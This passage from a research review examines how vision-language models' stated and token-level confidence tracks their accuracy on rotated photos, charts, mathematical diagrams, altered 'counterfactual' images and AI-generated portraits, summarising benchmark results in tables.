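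Niu and colleagues found that adding captions, depth maps and outlines of the objects did not consistently improve results. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 rotated photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, but whenever it improved at 90 degrees it got worse at 270, and vice versa. They suggest that the vision encoder may not pass on enough information about direction, or that the language model may not use it.

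A voting method worked better for GPT-4o. The researchers turned each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and asked about all four versions. They then subtracted the turn they had added:

original angle = (model's answer − added angle) mod 360

The final answer was the most common of the four results. GPT-4o's accuracy at 270 degrees rose from 21% to 86%, and it scored at least 80% at every angle. The method works because two of the four versions are always upright or upside down, and GPT-4o usually recognises those orientations. Agreement among the four results could also measure confidence, but Niu and colleagues report only the method's effect on accuracy.

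### Reading a rotated picture

*RotBench* tested whether models could tell how far a picture had been rotated. An ordinary user is more likely to photograph a sign sideways and ask what it says, and a model can answer that question without knowing the angle.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested whether models can read a rotated image and, separately, whether they can predict the effect of rotating one. They tested nine open models on 342 pairs of short strings whose characters still make sense upside down (66 becomes 99, for example). Six of the models read at least 93% of the strings correctly in both orientations. But when they saw only the original and had to predict how it would read upside down, they were right at most 6% of the time.

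The same weakness appeared when the researchers gave the strings as text, so the problem is not only visual. Wang and colleagues also used 68 pairs of pictures that show something different when turned upside down. All nine models were 12 to 19 points less accurate on the rotated version than on the original. This doesn't isolate the effect of rotation, because the two versions have different correct answers and one may be harder to name. The study did not measure confidence.

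Weaker evidence comes from a master's thesis by Mithila (2026), *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*. Gemma 3 described a few photographs differently when they were rotated, and it mistook an elderly man for an animal in one of them. The thesis classifies these errors by type but does not measure the model's confidence in them.

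### Unusual poses and camera angles

Rotating a photograph leaves the same surfaces visible, but an unusual camera angle changes what the picture shows. A car photographed from underneath shows its exhaust and axles but not the features that normally identify it. An overturned chair or a view from a head-worn camera may be just as rare in training data. Results on rotated photographs are therefore a poor substitute for tests of such views.

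Wang and colleagues cite *EgoOrientBench* and *SpinBench* as evidence that models struggle with directions and changes of viewpoint. They say the benchmarks test whether a model can recognise orientations, compare them or reason from another perspective. Errors on these tests do not by themselves show overconfidence. Overhead images differ from everyday photographs in scale and resolution as well as angle, so they cannot isolate the effect of angle.

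It is unclear whether assistants lose confidence more readily when a picture is degraded than when it shows an unfamiliar view. Noise can lower their confidence, and GPT-4V often refused to answer questions about blurred pictures. Of the studies here, only Ferdous measured confidence on rotated pictures, and those small tilts barely affected accuracy, so lower confidence was not warranted. A fair test would degrade one copy of each photograph and rotate another until accuracy fell equally, then compare the drops in confidence.

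## How well do they judge their own reading of charts, diagrams and scientific figures?

Most of the assistants tested on academic figures and mathematical diagrams judged their own reading poorly. General assistants from 2024 and 2025 said they were around 90% confident or more, whether they were right two thirds of the time or only a quarter of the time. There is less evidence on charts from scientific papers, because the main study recorded whether assistants admitted they couldn't read something but not how confident they were.

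### Why figures are easy to misread

A photograph usually contains several clues to its subject, so a model that misses a dog's tail can still recognise the dog from its ears and fur. In a figure, one detail can decide the answer. A point halfway up an axis that runs from 1 to 100 stands for about 50 if the axis is linear and 10 if it is logarithmic, and only the tick marks and their labels show which scale is used. A model that mixes up two legend entries can reverse a plot's conclusion even if it reads everything else correctly.

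The words on and around a figure make such mistakes harder to notice. A title or caption often suggests an answer that fits the topic, so a model can give a plausible value without reading the relevant bar or line. *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (2026) reviews evidence of both misreading and reliance on text, though these findings concern only accuracy. On scatter plots from materials science, models could recover the axes and legend but still produce incomplete or inaccurate tables of values, especially for dense plots. On scientific journal covers, they recognised the main objects but relied heavily on text and did worse without it.

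Still, an ordinary bar chart is probably much less out-of-domain than a CT slice, because developers can generate charts in large numbers for training.

### Stated confidence on academic and mathematical questions

Xuan and colleagues tested stated confidence on three collections of questions that include many figures. MMMU-Pro covers many academic disciplines, while MathVista and MathVision test mathematical reasoning about diagrams and other images. For MMMU-Pro and MathVision, the researchers prompted the model to reason step by step, then write its answer and a confidence from 0% to 100% between separate tags. The prompt included a sample reply with a confidence of 80%. They calculated ECE with ten bins.

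The table shows six instruction-tuned models, which their developers trained to follow requests but not specifically to reason at length before answering. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Model | MMMU-Pro, ten options | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% / 0.321 | 47.9% / 0.485 | 43.0% / 0.535 |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% / 0.383 | 42.3% / 0.518 | 33.6% / 0.618 |
| InternVL3-78B | 55.1% / 0.387 | 47.1% / 0.480 | 34.2% / 0.617 |
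| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% / 0.392 | 49.9% / 0.466 | 40.8% / 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7% / 0.496 | 45.5% / 0.418 | 24.9% / 0.660 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 38.7% / 0.492 | 42.6% / 0.482 | 28.3% / 0.612 |

Mean confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE, and it should be close to that sum because the calibration curves for MathVision show overconfidence across a wide range of confidence levels. For GPT-4.1, the sum is 97% on both MMMU-Pro and MathVision, although the model was 22 points less accurate on MathVision. Its mean confidence apparently did not fall at all on the harder questions.

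GPT-4.1 also apparently stayed just as confident when extra answer options, rather than the image, made the questions harder. On the version of MMMU-Pro with four options instead of ten, it scored 73.4% with an ECE of 0.231, so its mean confidence was again at most about 97%. Its accuracy was eight points lower with ten options. High confidence on these tests therefore can't be explained only by a failure to notice that a figure is hard to read.

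GPT-4.1's confidence still gave some indication of which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.689 on MMMU-Pro and 0.674 on MathVision. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's AUROC was 0.658 on MMMU-Pro but only 0.510 on MathVision. Its confidence was therefore almost useless for finding mistakes on mathematical diagrams. Some models trained to reason at length were much better calibrated, most clearly OpenAI's o3.

### Doubtful scores on MathVista

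The MathVista results need more caution than the others. All 14 models scored between 40% and 50%, which looks low compared with the scores their developers reported. The same models ranged from 18% to 56% on MathVision. Qwen2-VL-7B, the weakest model on MathVision, scored far higher on MathVista, while o3, the strongest, scored lower.

Scoring errors could produce this pattern. Xuan and colleagues used MathVista's official prompt but extracted the answers with the same tags as in their other tests. If some right answers did not fit the expected format, the software may have counted them as wrong.

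The AUROC for o3 is consistent with this explanation. It was 0.586 on MathVista, compared with 0.822 on MathVision. Suppose o3 was really right on 85 of every 100 MathVista questions, but the scoring accepted only 50. Of the 50 answers counted as wrong, 35 would then be right. If those 35 had the same spread of confidence as the accepted answers, comparing the two groups would give an AUROC of 0.5. With a true AUROC of 0.82, the measured value would be

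0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.82 = 0.60

which is close to the published figure. This is only a consistency check, and nothing in the paper confirms that the scoring failed. But if it did, it would also have inflated the ECE of every overconfident model, because each rejected right answer lowers measured accuracy and leaves confidence unchanged. GPT-4.1's ECE of 0.485 on MathVista may therefore be much too high, and the results on MMMU-Pro and MathVision are safer evidence.

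### The same problem as a picture and as text

A wrong answer about a diagram may come from misreading the diagram or from reasoning badly about it. IsoBench, a collection of problems that each exist both as a picture and as text, helps to separate the two. Xuan and colleagues gave models both versions and compared their calibration. The problems fall into four groups:

| Group | Examples of the task | Picture | Text |
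|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Is a function even, odd or neither? Is it convex? How many times does its slope change? | A plot of the function | Its equation |
| Algorithms | Are two points in a network connected? How much can flow between them? | A drawing of the network | A table of its connections |
| Games | Who won this chess game? What is the best next move? | The board | A list of the moves |
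| Science | Which of two solutions is more concentrated? | A diagram | A description of the diagram |

Seven of the eight instruction-tuned models had a higher ECE on the pictures than on the text. The exception, Qwen2-VL-7B, was also less accurate on the text. The next table gives Qwen2.5-VL-72B's results by group, with GPT-4.1's overall result for comparison.

| | Accuracy, picture | Accuracy, text | ECE, picture | ECE, text |
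|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.3% | 99.1% | 0.353 | 0.008 |
| Algorithms | 61.2% | 66.8% | 0.376 | 0.320 |
| Games | 24.1% | 41.1% | 0.724 | 0.534 |
| Science | 86.0% | 95.3% | 0.146 | 0.039 |
| All, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.7% | 78.2% | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| All, GPT-4.1 | 75.2% | 85.9% | 0.216 | 0.131 |

Switching from text to pictures lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy by 24.5 points and raised its ECE by 23.1. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 10.7 points and its ECE rose by 8.5. In both cases ECE rose by nearly as much as accuracy fell, which is roughly what one would expect if the models stated nearly the same confidence for both versions of a problem.

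The low ECE on text does not mean that the models knew their limits better there. Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved 99.1% of the mathematics problems from the equations, so it would have been almost perfectly calibrated even if it had always claimed near certainty. On the chess problems, which were hard in both forms, it was overconfident even with text, with an ECE of 0.534.

AUROC pooled over different kinds of problem also has to be read with care. Over all of IsoBench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better with text (AUROC 0.734) than with pictures (0.550), but much of that advantage must come from lower confidence on chess than on equations. The pooled figure for text is higher than the figure for any of the four groups of problems, which range from 0.495 to 0.715. The difference in confidence between groups is useful, but it doesn't help a user find the wrong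 answers within one kind of problem.

IsoBench also doesn't show that perception causes the whole drop in accuracy, because the image and text versions of a problem don't always require the same skill. To check whether a function is even, a model can replace x with −x in the equation and simplify. With a plot, it has to judge whether the two halves are mirror images, and an asymmetry may be too small to see. Equations and chess notation may also be more familiar to a language model than the corresponding pictures.

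The text also sometimes reveals the answer. In the published example of the question about who won a chess game, White's last move is marked with the symbol for checkmate. A model can name the winner by recognizing that symbol, without working out where any of the pieces are.

The science problems come closest to testing perception alone. For example, the text for the question about two solutions states that both have the same volume of solvent and the same number of particles, which the model would otherwise have to read from the diagram. On these problems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was about 9 points less accurate with the diagrams than with the text, compared with 39 points in mathematics, and its ECE was 11 points higher.

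*VL-Calibration* (2026) provides more direct evidence that misperception produces confident mistakes. It describes a manual review of 1,000 sampled answers from a model. Among the wrong answers with confidence above 0.40, the most common cause was an image detail that the model had misperceived or invented. In some of the others, the model had relied on general expectations over what the image showed. But 0.40 is a low bar for high confidence, and the review did not focus on charts.

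### Questions printed inside the image

People often send an assistant a screenshot that contains both a figure and the question about it. One version of MMMU-Pro tests this by putting the whole question, including the ten options, in the image. The prompt included an instruction to write out the question before solving it.

All eight instruction-tuned models were less accurate and had a higher ECE on this version. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 59.5%, and its ECE rose from 0.321 to 0.373. InternVL3-78B's accuracy fell the most, from 55.1% to 44.5%, and its ECE rose from 0.387 to 0.496. For both models, ECE rose by about as much as accuracy fell, so their confidence again seems to have stayed about the same.

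AUROC barely changed for most of the models. GPT-4.1's was 0.689 with the question as text and 0.691 with the question in the image. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, but was further from its accuracy when the question was in the image. A user who had learned to discount GPT-4.1's confidence on typed questions would have to discount it more for screenshots.

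### Unreadable labels in scientific charts

The tests above mix charts with other kinds of picture, but in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) focused on 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from 187 scientific papers. They blurred single labels or values and asked eight models about the blurred items. Human reviewers checked which of these a reader could work out from the rest of the chart.

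In one chart, the researchers blurred the label "Academic Funding". GPT-5.2 had described the original correctly, but when asked about the blurred label, it answered "Customer Support", which appears nowhere in the chart. It did not mention that the label was unreadable.

This was typical of GPT-5.2, which acknowledged the problem for only 8% of the 228 unrecoverable items and made up an answer for 96%, so it must have done both in a few cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem for 71%, and none of the other six models exceeded 19%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100 for describing intact figures, so how well a model read charts did not predict how often it acknowledged that one was unreadable.

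Oamen and colleagues call GPT-5.2 a "confident fabricator", but their test does not establish overconfidence because they did not ask the models how likely their answers were to be right. An accurate estimate would have been very low for the made-up answers to unrecoverable items, which were right only 5% to 14% of the time, depending on the model.

Guessing was more reasonable when the chart contained enough information to support a guess, such as a regular sequence of axis labels. On these items, 66% of the answers Gemini 3.1 Pro gave were correct, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. A well-calibrated assistant would give such answers with moderate confidence, and would refuse or report very low confidence when nothing in the chart supports a guess.

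How often the models reported an unreadable item also depended on the form of the request. GPT-5.2 did so in 23% of cases when it wrote a general description of a chart, but in 8% when the researchers asked about the item directly. Oamen and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness makes models more likely to give a definite answer to a direct question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, reported the problem more often when asked directly.

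### False captions and false premises

Oamen and colleagues also tested how easily a caption can mislead a model about a readable chart. They put two or three false claims in the caption and measured the share that the model's description corrected using the image. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.89. The small model Phi-4 Multimodal scored 0.05, so it nearly always followed the caption.

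Other tests put a false claim in the question. One question asked how a method with "approximately 20" errors compared with another, when the chart showed 14. Some questions mentioned a line or other element that did not exist. A model received 1 point for rejecting the false claim, half a point for hedging and none for accepting it.

| Model | Wrong number in the question | Element not in the chart | Question the chart can't answer |
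|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

Most of the models were good at recognising when a chart lacked the information needed for an answer, but they were worse at rejecting a false premise in the question. GPT-5.2 rarely declined to answer when a label was blurred, but its high score on unanswerable questions shows that it can decline. A test that used only one of these situations would give a misleading measure of how readily the model declines.

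GPT-4o wrote the test questions and graded the answers, which could have introduced some bias. Human reviewers checked the questions, and GPT-5.2's scores changed little when Mistral Large wrote the questions instead.

### Evidence from other measures of confidence

Token-level confidence can be much better calibrated than stated confidence on these tests, but not reliably. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that InternVL3-9B had a token-level ECE of only 0.047 on MathVista when it answered without reasoning first. But on the version of MMMU-Pro with the question inside the image, token-level ECE without reasoning was 0.168 for one model and 0.581 for another.

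*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested whether models could find errors in scientific manuscripts, including duplicated figures. Most models' confidence was close to zero, and only two of 498 evaluations, both of o3, reached full confidence. Confidence was only weakly related to success. With four attempts, GPT-4.1 found 44% of the figure duplications and o3 found none, although o3 was the best of the six models at finding errors in equations and proofs.

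These confidence results cover errors of every kind, so they don't show how sure the models were about the figures. Searching a whole manuscript for an unspecified mistake is also very different from answering a question about one chart. The results do show that models are not always highly confident with scientific material. None of these studies reports confidence separately for microscope images, which many scientific papers depend on.

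Asking a model specifically about its reading of an image may not give a better result. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B on tasks that were not limited to charts. The model wrote down what it saw, then its reasoning and answer, and separately rated its confidence in what it saw and in its reasoning from 0 to 10. The researchers varied parts of this written record and compared the resulting distributions of ratings using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The ratings of what the model saw often changed little, with a divergence of at most 0.1 in roughly 64% to 73% of cases.

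The rating therefore often depended little on what the model had written. It could still be informative, because the model also receives the image and the rating could reflect that. But if a model writes down the wrong value from an axis, a high rating for its vision is not good evidence that it checked that value.

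## What happens when an image contradicts what the model expects?

Assistants often give the answer that would be right for the usual version of the subject. For example, most models shown a picture of a dog with five legs answer that it has four. Pictures altered to contradict what is usually true are called counterfactual images. Two models were right less than 20% of the time on such images, but their stated confidence averaged 85% and 98%. The subject is familiar and the picture is clear, so the errors are hard to attribute to rarity or poor visibility.

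### Familiar subjects with one detail changed

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 on 1,392 images (464 different pictures at three sizes each). Image generators made the pictures of animals and logos, and code drew the rest. People reviewed the generated pictures and rejected any that were poor or debatable.

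| Subject | Change | Images | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 273 | 2.12% |
| Car and shoe logos | A different number of stripes, circles, curves or points | 207 | 6.13% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 120 | 9.25% |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26.25% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 84 | 2.26% |
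| Optical illusions | Half redrawn so that the well-known answer is wrong | 396 | 50.87% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.44% |

The average accuracy over the seven subjects is 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers matched the usual value. The illusions raise the average because they have yes/no questions, on which guessing scores 50%. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%.

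An expectation can come from the rest of the picture as well as from general knowledge. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns in the grids, so the models could not have memorised them, yet 56% of the wrong answers matched the pattern in the surrounding cells.

The five-legged puma shows how the test works. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated a puma seen from the side, then added a leg. On the unaltered pictures, all five models identified every subject and gave the right count, which for the puma is four. The researchers then asked three questions about the altered version:

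- How many legs does this animal have?
- Count the legs of this animal.
- Is this an animal with 4 legs?

The right answers are five, five and no. Four is the biased answer, while six would be an ordinary miscount. Across all 68 five-legged mammals, the models were right 2.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 3.7 never counted correctly.

On the yes/no question, mean accuracy across all seven subjects fell from 100% on the originals to 25.11% on the altered images, well below the 50% expected from guessing. However, the right answer was always "yes" for an original and "no" for an altered image, so a general tendency to say yes would produce the same pattern. Because of this problem, the counting questions are better evidence, and *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) left yes/no questions out of a similar test.

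### Removing the background and asking again

Vo and colleagues suspected that a picture's background encourages models to give the usual answer. When they removed the background, mean accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14% and the share of usual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%, though many of the new answers were also wrong. The edit substantially changed the design of some drawn subjects, such as flags, which may also have made them harder to recognise.

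Asking the models to double-check their answers raised accuracy by only 2.70 points, to 19.75%. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised it by 1.87 points. Printing the subject's name above the picture lowered it by 4.49 points.

A stronger hint helped GPT-4.1 much more than o4-mini. The researchers showed both models two labelled animals, one with four legs and one with five, and warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. In some replies, o4-mini disputed the example labels.

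### Results for newer models

Later models do better, but their accuracy varies by subject. GPT-5 scored 30.72% on Vo and colleagues' test, with 85% on chess pieces and only 5% on animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar failure on other pictures. GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of the originals but only 15.1% of the altered versions, and 84.5% of its answers to the altered versions followed the usual expectation. On medical images, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 31.5%. Altering an image does not always make a question harder, since GPT-5 was more accurate on altered industrial images (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

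Alzahrani and colleagues made 554 pairs of pictures that differed in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. They had sixteen models choose from four possible counts, with extended reasoning turned off where possible. The models included some released in 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

| | Usual count | Altered count |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
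| Mean of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | not listed here | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | not listed here | 62.1% |

In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count. They gave it in about two thirds of cases when the editing had removed a part, such as one of four legs, compared with 22% to 36% when it had added parts.

These scores are much higher than those of the five models Vo and colleagues tested, but the tests use different pictures, and guessing among four options scores 25%. Larger models were usually more accurate on altered pictures in Alzahrani and colleagues' test, but in two open model families that Vo and colleagues tested, the larger model gave the usual answer more often.

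### Does the model miss the change or disregard it?

A model shown a five-legged puma might answer "four" because its vision encoder doesn't register the fifth leg. Or the encoder might register the leg, but the language model gives more weight to its knowledge that pumas have four. In the first case, the model has no internal evidence that could lower its confidence, but in the second it has that evidence and fails to use it.

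Vo and colleagues looked for that evidence in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the vectors from the model's vision encoder.

| What produced the answer | Four or five legs? | Four or five rectangles? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
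| The full model | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The full model answered "four" for over 99% of the five-legged animals, even though its last layer still contained information about the extra leg. This favours the second explanation, with some reservations. The classifier learned from 5,598 labelled pictures, so it may have used information that the language model never learned to use. The five-legged pictures had also been edited an extra time, and the classifier could have detected traces of that editing instead of counting legs. The full model was poor even at counting rectangles, so expectation explains only part of its failure with animals.

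Alzahrani and colleagues' controls support the same conclusion. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name in the question does not prompt the usual count. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images were altered. Both gains were small and left the models far below human accuracy. Attention, the weight a model gives to each visual token as it processes the input, was also lower on the relevant parts when the models gave a biased answer.

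Colour allows a cleaner comparison because it requires no counting. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks models either what colour the object is or what colour it usually is. The analysis covers only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, so the model could see the unusual colour and recall the normal one. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) also found parts of Gemma 3 that directed attention to the odd object in a scene, such as oranges on an operating table, but it measured this on only 20 images.

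Training can recover some of the lost accuracy. According to *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0% on the altered animals but near the maximum on animal-counting questions without the bias. After training on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals, they scored between 22% and 35% on the altered animals.

Some errors are probably failures to see. The five models that Vo and colleagues tested scored 0.44% on car logos, which fill a small part of the picture, and 17.57% on the larger shoe logos. For animals, the evidence suggests that models often register the extra leg but don't use it. Only the developers can run the classifier test on closed models such as GPT-5, so for those models this remains an inference.

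### Confidence on altered images

Vo and colleagues measured confidence for only two of the models they tested, o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7. They ran each model five times on every counting question, then asked in a second message how confident it was in its answer.

| | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| Agreement between five answers | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Stated confidence | 84.7% | 97.8% |
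| Gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in points | 65.2 | 81.5 |

Both models were extremely overconfident by either measure. Their confidence must also have been high on the wrong answers themselves. Even if Sonnet 3.7 stated 100% for every right answer, its mean confidence when wrong was at least

(0.978 − 0.162) / (1 − 0.162) = 0.97

For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 81%. Asking again would rarely have helped, since at least one of the five answers was right for only 27% of questions on average.

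The researchers chose pictures for which the usual answer is wrong, so these gaps do not describe everyday use. Nearly every puma that people photograph has four legs, so a model that always answers "four" with 98% confidence would be well calibrated on ordinary pictures. But the gaps show that the models' confidence did not respond to the evidence in the picture. Sonnet 3.7's average confidence could have fallen by at most about two points between the original and altered images, while its accuracy fell from 100% to 16%.

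*Separating Capability from Confidence* proposes a score for how consistently a medical assistant's confidence in an answer falls when the image contradicts it. The test keeps the answer fixed, replaces the decisive image evidence with realistic evidence for a different answer, and checks whether confidence falls. A score of 0.5 means that confidence shows no consistent response, and 1.0 means that it always falls. The method avoids blank images because they are artificial and have no valid alternative answer. Applied to the puma, it would test whether confidence in "four" falls when the fifth leg appears.

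Vo and colleagues also infer overconfidence from o4-mini's behaviour, because it cropped or enlarged pictures for only 30% of questions when it had the tools to do so. This is weak evidence, since a model may skip a tool for other reasons. They did not measure token-level confidence, so the probability of "four" may have fallen even though the answer stayed the same. For the 2026 models, Alzahrani and colleagues report accuracy and how often the models gave the usual answer, which shows that the models made errors but not how confident they were.

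### Is the picture real or AI-generated?

An AI-generated picture does not necessarily contradict what the model expects. Alzahrani and colleagues used AI to generate both their ordinary and altered pictures, and the models answered 91.6% of the questions about the ordinary ones correctly, so AI generation alone did not cause the errors. Deciding whether a picture is real is a separate task, and models vary widely in their confidence on it.

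*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 66 real portraits and 132 made by ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3. Each model first received four labelled examples, then judged one portrait at a time and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the models with 1,667 adults who had done the same task. The last column of the table shows the overconfidence gap, calculated with balanced accuracy.

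| | Real portraits called AI | AI portraits called real | Confidence gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 12.9% | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.7% | 0% | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 21.2% | −6.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 12.1% | 59.1% | +28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5% | 81.8% | +29 |
| Adults | 14.3% | 15.3% | – |

The two leading models from July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, were not clearly overconfident, while most of the 14 models tested in June were. Some of the gaps between confidence and accuracy would be larger if calculated with ordinary accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick got 45% of the 198 portraits right, because two thirds were AI-generated and it judged most of those to be real. If its mean confidence of 87.5% is a plain average over all the portraits, its gap is closer to 43 points. The same calculation gives a gap of about two points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

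The July models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the June models' did. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.5 points more confident when right than when wrong, and Claude Fable 5 was 9.3 points more confident. For most of the June models, the difference was within two points of zero. One of the three most accurate June models accepted a generated portrait as natural with a confidence of 95.

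A model's explanation is not much help in spotting such mistakes. The models often cited overly smooth skin as a sign of AI, both when they correctly identified generated images and when they wrongly rejected real photographs. None of their 3,738 explanations expressed uncertainty or mentioned intuition, which 49% of the human participants said they had used.

The test uses only portraits, and its two image generators date from July 2025. The portraits have been online since August 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. People's 85% accuracy here may not carry over to other pictures. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that American adults did little better than chance on images from generators released since 2025.

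### Fakes in circulation

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several assistants about fakes and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and royal fall-outs, in some cases after Full Fact had published articles about it. Full Fact did not score the assistants' confidence.

In a similar test with videos, the media analysis company NewsGuard made 20 clips of false news events with OpenAI's Sora, removed the visible watermark and asked three chatbots whether each clip was real or AI-generated. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, Grok failed to identify 95% of them as AI-generated, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. These error rates don't measure confidence, and because every clip was fake, they don't show how often the chatbots would have called real footage AI-generated.

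With the watermark left in place, Gemini identified every clip, while ChatGPT still failed in 7.5% of cases and Grok in 30%. Grok attributed one clip, about Pakistan supplying fighter jets to Iran, to "Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist. It apparently mistook the watermark for the name of a news channel.

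## Is their calibration worse than on ordinary photographs?

Suppose an assistant reports 90% confidence in every answer. If it is right 80% of the time on holiday photographs and 50% of the time on CT scans, its overconfidence gap is 10 points on the photographs and 40 on the scans, even though it behaves identically on both. In general,

increase in gap = fall in accuracy − fall in confidence

so the gap stays the same only if confidence falls as far as accuracy does.

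Models are usually less confident on harder material, but their confidence falls less than their accuracy. This happened with Qwen3-VL-8B on open-ended questions about scans, and to a lesser degree with three older models when they went from photographs to mathematical diagrams. But the diagrams were much harder than the photographs, so the wider gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't show that unfamiliarity does any harm beyond making the models less accurate.

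### Calibration before and after visual fine-tuning

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured token-level confidence for Qwen-VL and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. One of their tests was MMBench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, including some diagrams. They tested each model before and after visual fine-tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions about images.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
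|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.2% → 74.1% | 44.8% → 75.7% | 0.118 → 0.075 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63.6% → 74.1% | 42.3% → 83.6% | 0.235 → 0.101 |
| Qwen-VL → Qwen-VL-Chat | 74.2% → 76.2% | 60.4% → 75.5% | 0.137 → 0.079 |

All three models were underconfident before fine-tuning. Afterwards, two had a mean confidence within two points of their accuracy, and only LLaVA-1.5-13B was clearly overconfident, by 9.5 points. These gaps are much smaller than most of those on scans.

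Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison on six other collections and concluded that fine-tuning had no consistent effect on calibration. ECE fell in 12 of the 21 comparisons and rose in nine. But on MathVerse, a set of questions about mathematical diagrams, ECE rose for all three models. LLaVA-1.5-7B's confidence on the diagrams rose from 23.5% to 41.4%, while its accuracy fell from 23.8% to 21.5%, about what guessing among four options would give.

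Another of their experiments suggests why. When they replaced the pictures with accurate written descriptions, the LLaVA models were much more confident with the text than with the pictures before fine-tuning, but only slightly more confident afterwards. Fine-tuning seems to raise a model's confidence on pictures generally, which improves calibration on MMBench, where the models had been underconfident, but worsens it on diagrams that they still can't read.

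### A model that was 99.9% sure of everything

A newer open model did far worse on photographs. Erol tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard collection about everyday photographs. The measure was again token-level confidence, averaged over the words of the answer. Every answer had a confidence of at least 90%, and the mean was 99.9%. Accuracy was 55.6%, which gives an ECE of 0.443.

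Researchers call confidence saturated when it barely varies. A threshold below 99.9% would accept nearly every answer, right or wrong, and a higher one would reject nearly all of them.

Saturation comes easily to the output layer. If only two words are in contention and the raw score of the first exceeds that of the second by d, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A lead of 7 already gives a probability of 99.9%, and doubling it to 14 gives 99.9999%, which looks the same on any reliability plot. Erol cautions that short answers contribute to this. VQAv2 answers are often single words such as "red", and instruction tuning makes models put nearly all the probability on one such word, whether or not it is right.

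Short answers can't be the whole cause, because the model was just as confident when it wrote captions for 2,000 photographs. All the captions fell in the top confidence bin, so ECE is the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. With an accuracy of 91.1% and an ECE of 0.087, mean confidence was 99.8%. Such high confidence is odd because most photographs have many equally good captions, so a model should rarely be certain of the next word. One possible explanation is that the software recorded the probabilities after applying a very low temperature, which would push them towards 1 whatever the raw scores were.

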